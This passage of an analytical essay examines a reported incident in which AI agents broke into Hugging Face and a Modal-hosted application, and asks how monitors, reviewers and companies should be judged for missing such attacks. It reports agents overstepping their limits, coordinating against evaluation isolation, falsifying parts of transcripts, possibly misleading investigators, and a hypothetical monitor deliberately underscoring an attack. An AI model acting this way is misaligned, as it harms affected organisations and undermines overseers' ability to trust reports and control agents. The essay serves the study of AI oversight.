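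A second gap in the evidence is that OpenAI has not published the false alarm rate behind its claim, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the true alarm would have stood out. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that detecting misbehaviour in a single transcript is different from raising useful alarms across millions of them. The July runs launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 30,000, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 28,800 that never used the message board. Responders would have received 288 false alarms from these runs alone and, at half an hour each, would have needed 144 hours to check them.

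A page "more than a day" before the Hugging Face break-in could also have come too late for a customer of the cloud platform Modal. Agents broke into an application that the customer ran there about 44 hours before they first obtained data from inside Hugging Face. A page 30 hours before the Hugging Face break-in would have fitted OpenAI's statement but come after the break-in on Modal.

Paging responders does not by itself stop a run. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in, and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but the run continued. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore be the more important change. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The June 27 alert was correct, so the rule would have required a pause if someone had classed the alert as severe enough. The rule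 will be disruptive if false alarms are common, and tired responders may then start classing alerts as less severe than they are.

A fair test of the claim would use the monitor as it was on July 7, with the same threshold and instructions. OpenAI would run it on every transcript from that week in order of arrival, including those of agents that did nothing wrong, and report when the first true alarm came and how many false alarms came before it. OpenAI could also run the improved monitor on a later, unrelated incident to test whether the improvements help with anything besides a repeat of this attack.

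### Hindsight and outcome bias

People who investigate an attack have the same problem as the improved monitor, since they already know what to look for. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result removed little of the effect.

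*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person deciding could not have known the outcome. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), people read about a doctor who chose a risky heart operation for a patient. They rated the decision as better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. Those who were asked whether the outcome should count generally agreed that it should not.

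Professionals also judge the same decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

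The closest parallel to a missed attack is in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), which asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Of those told that the flood had happened, more than half thought the city had been negligent not to pay. Warning people about hindsight did not significantly change their answers.

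OpenAI's wording leaves this matter open. Its blog post says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says only that they "could have", meaning that an earlier response was possible. "Should have" also means that people fell short of what could be expected of them at the time, which is much harder to judge fairly after the event.

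Some of the criticism still holds if we ignore the outcome. The June responders had found agents using a message board in an evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart. Even without knowing about Hugging Face, they could have seen that an important assumption had failed. It is less certain how serious a mistake it was to let the run continue. That depends on how many similar alerts the staff had seen that month, what their instructions were, and whether they had the authority to stop a large experiment themselves.

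Outcome bias also makes people too lenient when nothing bad follows. In May, agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face, with no known link to the July attack. If the July break-in had failed, people might have judged the decision to restart a competent repair. An organisation that traces only disasters will overlook the same poor decisions when they happen to end well, so it should also apply the six questions to some near misses.

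### Replaying the decision blind

Telling people to ignore the outcome works badly, so it is better to withhold it. In a *blind replay*, reviewers who know nothing about the attack see the original alarm among ordinary ones and decide what to do about each. They get the same screen, information and time as the person who made the real decision.

Evidence from medicine suggests that knowing the outcome changes what reviewers find. Harvey, Fajardo and Innis (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast Carcinoma*, examined the earlier mammograms of women who were later found to have cancer. Radiologists found signs of cancer in about 40% of cases when they read the mammograms blind, and in about 75% when they knew about the cancer. An investigator who relied on the second figure would blame the original radiologists for missing many signs that competent colleagues would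 also have missed.

The retailer could do the same after a reviewer approves an attack. Suppose ten other reviewers each read 20 alarms, including the one for the missed attack. These 200 reviews would use a full week of the audit budget. If eight of the ten also approve the attack, the retailer should look first at the reviewers' working conditions, as it would with planted alarms. If only two approve it, the original reviewer did worse than most colleagues would have. Ten people give only a rough estimate, because eight approvals out of ten are compatible with a true approval rate from about 44% to 97%.

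In this replay, one alarm in 20 is an attack, compared with about one in 50 in the retailer's normal queue. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the replay may make the attack look slightly easier to catch than it was. If most reviewers still miss it, that is strong evidence in the original reviewer's favour. The retailer could match the real queue by giving each reviewer 50 alarms, but that would require 500 reviews.

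Replays work less well for famous incidents. Any security engineer asked today about agents using a message board will think of Hugging Face. OpenAI could have run a replay of the June 27 alert in the first days after the attack, with staff who had not yet heard the details. It could still try one with changed names and circumstances, though some participants would probably recognize the incident.

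A decision such as the July 7 restart is harder to replay because it drew on reports and conversations as well as a single alarm. Somebody has to assemble a file for the participants to read, and a person who knows the outcome will be tempted to give the message board too much prominence. The file should contain only what dated records show the approvers had received by July 7. One group could read this file, and a second group could read the same file with a note about the message board added. If the second group refused the restart much more often, this would be good evidence that the failure lay in passing on information rather than in the approvers' judgement.

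### Who investigates the investigator's client

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research carried out the main outside investigation, but their agreement with OpenAI limited it to seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

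OpenAI also set the dates covered, June 26 to July 13. This period excluded the sightings in May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own cluster, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read came from July 7 or later. The outside evidence therefore helps mainly with the second of the six tracing questions, whether there was anything for a monitor to see. The answers about coverage, alarms and authority depend on OpenAI's own account. What that account includes is probably true, since it makes the company look bad. The greater worry is what may be missing, such as why the on-call staff thought in June that the run could continue.

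The three investigators disclosed other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model, and had to ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. They state that these removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

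The investigators needed that access because they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Somebody should check whether they do before anyone relies on either record.

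In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating the removals. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows that an investigator can be unpaid and still depend on the company's goodwill. Singh argues that evaluators need more time, a remit that covers company decisions, and access that is protected when their findings are unwelcome.

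OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and it increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. This made the findings on the agents much stronger, but the subject of the investigation stayed the same.

METR had asked for more access before it began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, to find out how the behaviour arose and whether the planned repairs would work. That access would have helped a great deal in explaining the agents' behaviour. To explain the rest of the incident, investigators would also need the alarm records, the messages between teams and the names of the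 people who could have stopped the runs.

A company is more likely to grant such access before it has anything to hide. The retailer could choose an outside investigator now, agree in writing that the investigator may interview managers as well as reviewers, and give up the right to edit anything except trade secrets and customers' data. It could also have an outside party keep a dated copy of each alarm and each decision to restart, so the investigator would not have to rely on people's memories of what they knew at the time.

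## When the monitor gets the blame: experiments, court cases and law

Tracing a missed attack shows which decisions mattered. Employers, prosecutors, juries and the press then decide who loses a job, who pays and who goes to court, and their decisions don't always match the trace's findings. The person or model that checked the attack last is easy to blame.

### Why the last checker is easy to blame

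Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly manually. Two of the three had spent most of their flight hours in aircraft where pilots mainly watch the automation. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. French investigators listed system feedback and training among the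 causes, along with the crew's responses, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish gives several reasons for this pattern. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it hands over an emergency that few people could handle, only the pilot can officially have failed. The term "human error" also generally refers to errors by the operator, rather than by designers or managers.

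A reviewer of AI alarms is in a similar position. If the monitor flags an attack and she approves it, the usual measure counts this as a success for the monitor, however confusing the alarm was.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to know about the fault and the story became public only after months of inquiry. People are more likely to blame the operator when an accident is immediately famous and the operator had some chance to act. Her paper shows how people can misplace blame, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because she chose a few well-known accidents and studied public perceptions.

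### Overseers who blame themselves

People who oversee a machine may also accept blame they don't deserve. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flight videos in which the drone got into trouble, and had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but people could select six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. A simulated AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe.

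Afterwards, people rated their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. The effect was large, with group membership accounting for roughly a third of the variation in the ranked answers. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. People with only one action also felt they knew less and had done less to cause the crash.

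Removing options made the drone safer only when it left people with no choice. People with one action, which was always the right one in the first nine flights, made better decisions than the rest, while those with two did no better than those with six. A designer therefore couldn't have made the drone safer here by removing options without also making people feel less responsible.

Faas and colleagues had arranged for the drone to crash on the last flight whatever anybody chose, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. People with six actions had no more power to save the drone on that flight than people with one, yet they felt more responsible afterwards. Their earlier mistakes may explain part of the difference, because the questionnaire came at the end and covered the whole session. But the result suggests that people judge their responsibility partly by how much choice they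 appear to have. A reviewer who has four seconds to read a screen might likewise feel more responsible because it has "approve" and "refuse" buttons.

Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such pseudo-choices. People could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything would not have helped the drone.

Participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, and their ratings of the developer did not change with the number of options. According to the paper's abstract, their ratings of the AI did not change either, but the results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Participants took part online, had only brief training and did not risk losing a real drone. The study measures how responsible people feel, which may be quite different from their actual responsibility.

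### A conviction and a $243 million verdict

Two car crashes show how differently the law can treat a distracted person and the company whose automation that person was supposed to watch.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. An Uber safety driver sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

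The full report makes it hard to defend the driver completely. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down for nearly a third of it. If she had been paying attention, she would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone.

The report is also damaging to Uber. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could not account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed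 it to run more cars and gave the remaining operator more to do.

Uber knew that its drivers used their phones. It caught 18 of them in the 11 months to February 2018, even though its supervisors rarely checked the in-car videos. The NTSB concludes that humans are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. This resembles the low-prevalence effect in people who search for rare targets.

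Prosecutors dealt with Uber and the driver separately. In March 2019, the prosecutor Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the driver, first charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The prosecutor at that hearing said the driver "had one job and one job only". The driver's lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions and that a crash was only a matter of time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

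The driver had the authority and, for a few seconds, the ability to stop the car. She deserved some of the blame, so she was not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. But the conviction did not address the decisions that put one person in charge of a boring task that people do badly. Polk may have had good legal grounds for not charging the company, because a crime is hard to prove when the failure consists of many small decisions by different people. For the same reason, criminal law is a poor way to find out who is responsible for a missed attack.

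The second crash led to a civil trial. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. CBT News reports that McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault.

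In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). These sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

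Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Chamber lists the case as pending, so the result may still change.

The percentages in the Tesla verdict divide the compensation but not the blame. Otherwise, Tesla's smaller share would be hard to reconcile with punitive damages nearly five times as large as its part of the compensation. A jury can evidently hold a driver mostly responsible for a crash and still think the carmaker deserves severe punishment for its own conduct.

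The two cases show that a distracted human checker doesn't necessarily protect the company that relied on them. The results don't establish a trend towards blaming companies, because the cases went through different kinds of court, and one driver was an employee while the other was a customer. Neither court had to consider a monitor, an agent or a deliberate attack.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

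The EU's AI Act sets duties for human oversight that apply before anything goes wrong, and divides them between two parties. Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk AI system or has it developed, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

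Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the company that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, if it finds a serious risk, suspend use and tell the provider.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

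Most coding agents, including the retailer's, would fall outside both articles because writing software is not on the high-risk list. But if the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants, it would have a deployer's duties for that agent.

The two articles come close to requiring both authority and capacity. They require people who can understand the system and are allowed to stop it, but set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of alarms per reviewer. A company could train its reviewers well, give each a stop button, and still send them 300 alarms a day. A regulator might decide that such reviewers lack the necessary support, but the Act leaves that to interpretation.

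The duties and fines fall on companies, and the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An individual reviewer has no duties under either article. The Act also has no general scheme for compensating victims, who have to rely on other laws. One of these is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. The directive would do little for the retailer itself, because it compensates individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes.

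### Oversight does not transfer accountability

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use an invented case to ask whether a reviewer who approved an agent's proposals to freeze customers' accounts was accountable for the freezes. The agent manages loans for a lender, and the reviewer approves about 300 of its proposals a day. An audit later finds that the agent treated women worse than men with the same risk of not repaying.

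They answer that it did not. On their reading, oversight under Article 14 is a control that the company must install and maintain, and the company remains accountable under data protection law for how it uses people's data. They treat the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and say that the lender should repair the stage where the agent formed its proposals.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them what they need to supervise an agent, which turns users into "liability sponges". As an example, they quote OpenAI's launch announcement for an agent, in which the company told users "you're always in control". They recommend that companies assign oversight only to people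 with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

Darapaneni and colleagues present their view as a proposition, and note that no court has yet divided responsibility between the company behind an agent and the person who reviewed its actions. The proposition seems right about accountability. If approval transferred accountability to the reviewer, a company could avoid any risk by hiring one person to approve whatever the agent did.

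The reviewer can sometimes be at fault, for example if she has ten minutes for each proposal and approves them all without reading them. The lender must still answer to its customers, but it may also discipline her. Approval of a bad proposal is therefore not enough evidence to blame either the reviewer or the design. An investigator also needs to know the workload and how other reviewers did under the same conditions.

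### When a checker should be liable

*Gatekeepers* (1986), by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, gives the best-known argument for holding checkers liable, which the arguments so far might seem to count against. A *gatekeeper* is a private party that can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company cannot sell its shares if an accountant refuses to certify its figures. Holding the gatekeeper liable can prevent wrongdoing that penalties for the wrongdoer do not deter.

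Kraakman sets four conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter serious misconduct. The gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to prevent that misconduct. The gatekeeper must be able to stop it reliably, so that the wrongdoer can't go to somebody else. And the law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The first condition fits AI agents unusually well, because nobody can fine an agent and it may have little to lose. The second will often hold too, because the customer suffers most of the damage from a missed attack, while the monitor's supplier loses some reputation. The other two depend on the protocol. A reviewer who sees 4% of the alarms can't stop attacks reliably, whatever the penalty. The company that decides how many alarms people read can often do much more to stop them, so it is the better target for gatekeeper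 liability.

Under ordinary negligence law, liability also depends on what the checker could reasonably have done. A reviewer is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person would in her position. In many legal systems, her employer then has to pay for harm she causes through carelessness at work, so the cost falls on the party that sets her workload. Even when the employer has to pay, the employee can still be prosecuted, as happened in the Uber case.

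Auditors have faced the question of a checker's duty for more than a century. In the English case *Re Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), a manager had exaggerated the value of the company's stock for years, and the auditors had accepted his certificates without checking them. The Court of Appeal held that the auditors were not liable. Lord Justice Lopes described an auditor as "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". An auditor could rely on trusted employees, but had to investigate thoroughly if something looked suspicious.

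Modern auditors must go further and obtain *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The revised version of ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, applies to financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026. It puts more emphasis on professional scepticism and requires auditors of listed companies to say more in their reports about how they dealt with the risk of fraud. An auditor can still miss a clever fraud without having done anything wrong.

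Reasonable assurance is a sensible model for monitoring, because it judges checkers by how they worked and not only by whether an attack got through. The watchdog rule fits worse, because the Kingston auditors had no reason to doubt the manager they trusted, while a company that monitors its agent has already decided not to trust it fully. Someone who designs a monitor to accept the agent's own account of its work repeats the auditors' mistake without that excuse, and should have to explain why.

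Holding a checker liable therefore seems fair when the checker had the means to detect the problem, the relevant information and the power to stop the harm.

| Checker | Means and information | Power to stop the harm | Is liability fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety driver | A clear view of the road for several seconds | The brake and the steering wheel | Yes, for her own inattention |
| A reviewer with ten minutes and a clear alarm | Enough of both | She can refuse the command | Yes, if she did not read it |
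| A reviewer with 300 alarms a day | Too little time to use the information | She can refuse the command | No, look at who set the workload |
| A reviewer who reads transcripts the next day | Enough of both | None over what has already happened | Only for failing to report it |
| A supplier that knows of a fault in its monitor | Its own tests and customers' reports | It can warn customers or withdraw the model | Yes, if it kept quiet |

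The same reviewer can move from one row to another during a single shift, so her employer can't fairly judge her review of the last alarm of a long day by the same standard as her review of the first. This is another reason to record how long each review took.

### What blaming an AI monitor can mean

Blame loses most of its usual meaning when the monitor is an AI model. The monitor can perform badly and cause a miss, and its owner can retrain or replace it, but it can't pay compensation or be punished in the sense that matters to a victim. Elish makes the same point about machines in general and considers it a reasonable motive for looking for a human to hold accountable. That search goes wrong when people choose whoever was nearest to the failure.

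Singhal, who studies AI governance, argues that companies' safety frameworks and the laws based on them describe failure mainly as something a model does, such as evading control or undermining safeguards. When the model fails, it is "the only party in view", and the account leaves out the people who produced its training data, ranked its outputs, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its tests. Singhal calls this the mirror image of a moral crumple zone, because the model is blamed and the people behind it are protected.

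In this view, saying that a model "went rogue" describes a gap in human judgement as something the machine did. The *conscience fallacy* is the belief that a system is safe because its developers have given the model good judgement. Singhal wants incident reports to state who made the decisions, as well as what the model did.

That last proposal applies directly to monitors. "The monitor missed it" is often a true statement about cause, but it leaves out who chose the monitor, who tested it and who accepted its miss rate. A company that replaces the model and investigates no further may give the next one the same bad instructions. Singhal also notes that a flaw in one model affects every deployment at once, whereas a colleague might catch one person's mistake. If a supplier's monitor misreads consent, it may do so for every customer. Each customer will see only its own few misses, so only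 the supplier could notice the pattern.

The broader argument goes too far in places. Singhal concedes that the same frameworks and laws put duties on developers and deployers, so they don't place all the blame on the model. He also accepts that training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors expected. If so, describing what the model did is necessary to find out what went wrong, as it was after the attack on Hugging Face. An incident report that names every responsible manager but doesn't explain the monitor's error would also be incomplete.

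### If the trusted monitor was not trustworthy

In a harder case, the retailer discovers that its monitor recognised the agent's attack and deliberately gave it a low score. Testing the monitor's hit rate more carefully might not have revealed this, because the monitor may have behaved well in every test. The failure was in the judgement, made by somebody at the retailer or its supplier, that this model was unlikely to work against its overseers.

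Who deserves blame depends on what those people knew. If the supplier had seen signs of sabotage in its own tests and kept them quiet, it deserves most of the blame. If the supplier had disclosed them and the head of security chose the model anyway because it was cheap, the blame moves to the retailer. If both tested the model as well as anyone could at the time, perhaps nobody is to blame. If outsiders tampered with the model, they are the main wrongdoers, rather than the model.

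In all of these cases, the retailer still owes its customers an explanation and working systems, and the supplier still has to find out what is wrong with a model that other companies are using. The two can agree in their contract who pays if the monitor turns out to be untrustworthy, since they may never be able to prove that anyone was at fault. When the retailer chooses the model, it should also record its evidence for calling the model "trusted". Otherwise, later documents will repeat the word without anybody remembering the basis for it.

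The retailer would have trouble proving its case because it can't inspect how the supplier trained the monitor. Singhal suggests that a developer that keeps its methods closed should have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. This would put the burden of proof on the party with the information. But it could also make a supplier pay for misses caused by a customer's careless settings, which the supplier may not be able to inspect either. Under a fairer rule, each side would have to produce the records it controls, and a court would assume the worst about any that were missing.

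### Punishing only the misses

The obvious response to a missed attack is to penalise misses. A developer can penalise the monitor in training for every attack it lets through, a customer can fine the supplier, and a manager can discipline reviewers.

If misses are the only errors that count, the best strategy is to flag everything. Under the cost rule for setting thresholds, the threshold falls to zero when false alarms carry no weight. The monitor then flags all 100,000 of the retailer's weekly actions and has a perfect hit rate. But the reviewers can still read only 200 of them, so they will catch an attack about once every 83 weeks, the same rate as with no monitor.

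A small penalty for false alarms is not enough either. The table uses the bell-curve model from the earlier examples and a monitor that answers only yes or no, so the reviewers have to choose among its alarms at random.

| Penalty for a miss, compared with a false alarm | Alarms a week | Attacks flagged, out of ten | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 times as large | About 200 | 3.5 | About 2 |
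| 2,500 times as large | About 3,600 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Any size, with false alarms free | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

The right penalty ratio depends on the audit budget as well as on the harm an attack can do. A careful manager might choose the middle row's ratio of 2,500 to 1, because an attack costs $50,000 and a review costs $20. That ratio gives the wrong result because a flag that nobody reads prevents no damage, and each extra false alarm can push a real attack out of the queue.

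Banks are a human example, since many countries require them to report suspicious payments and fine them if they fail to report money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, used a formal model to show that very high fines lead banks to report payments that are not very suspicious. More reports can then give the authorities less information, because the important ones are harder to pick out. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would act as a penalty for false alarms.

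AI monitors can learn the same habit, much as the small auditing model in Rosu and Wang's experiments learned to fabricate findings. People can learn it too. A reviewer who could lose her job for approving an attack, but never for refusing harmless work, has good reason to refuse anything she doesn't immediately understand. If she did, programmers would look for ways to bypass her review.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Uber's engineers held back emergency braking partly because false alarms were a nuisance. They relied on the driver to catch what the system missed, but the driver wasn't watching the road.

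The retailer can avoid both by setting the false alarm rate first. It could pay its supplier according to the hit rate on unseen test attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.2%, which produces about as many alarms as its reviewers can read. Flagging everything would then earn the supplier nothing. It could test reviewers on a mix of planted attacks and harmless actions that look suspicious, and count errors on both. It should judge the people who set the threshold and the audit budget by how many attacks the whole protocol catches, since only they can change both settings.
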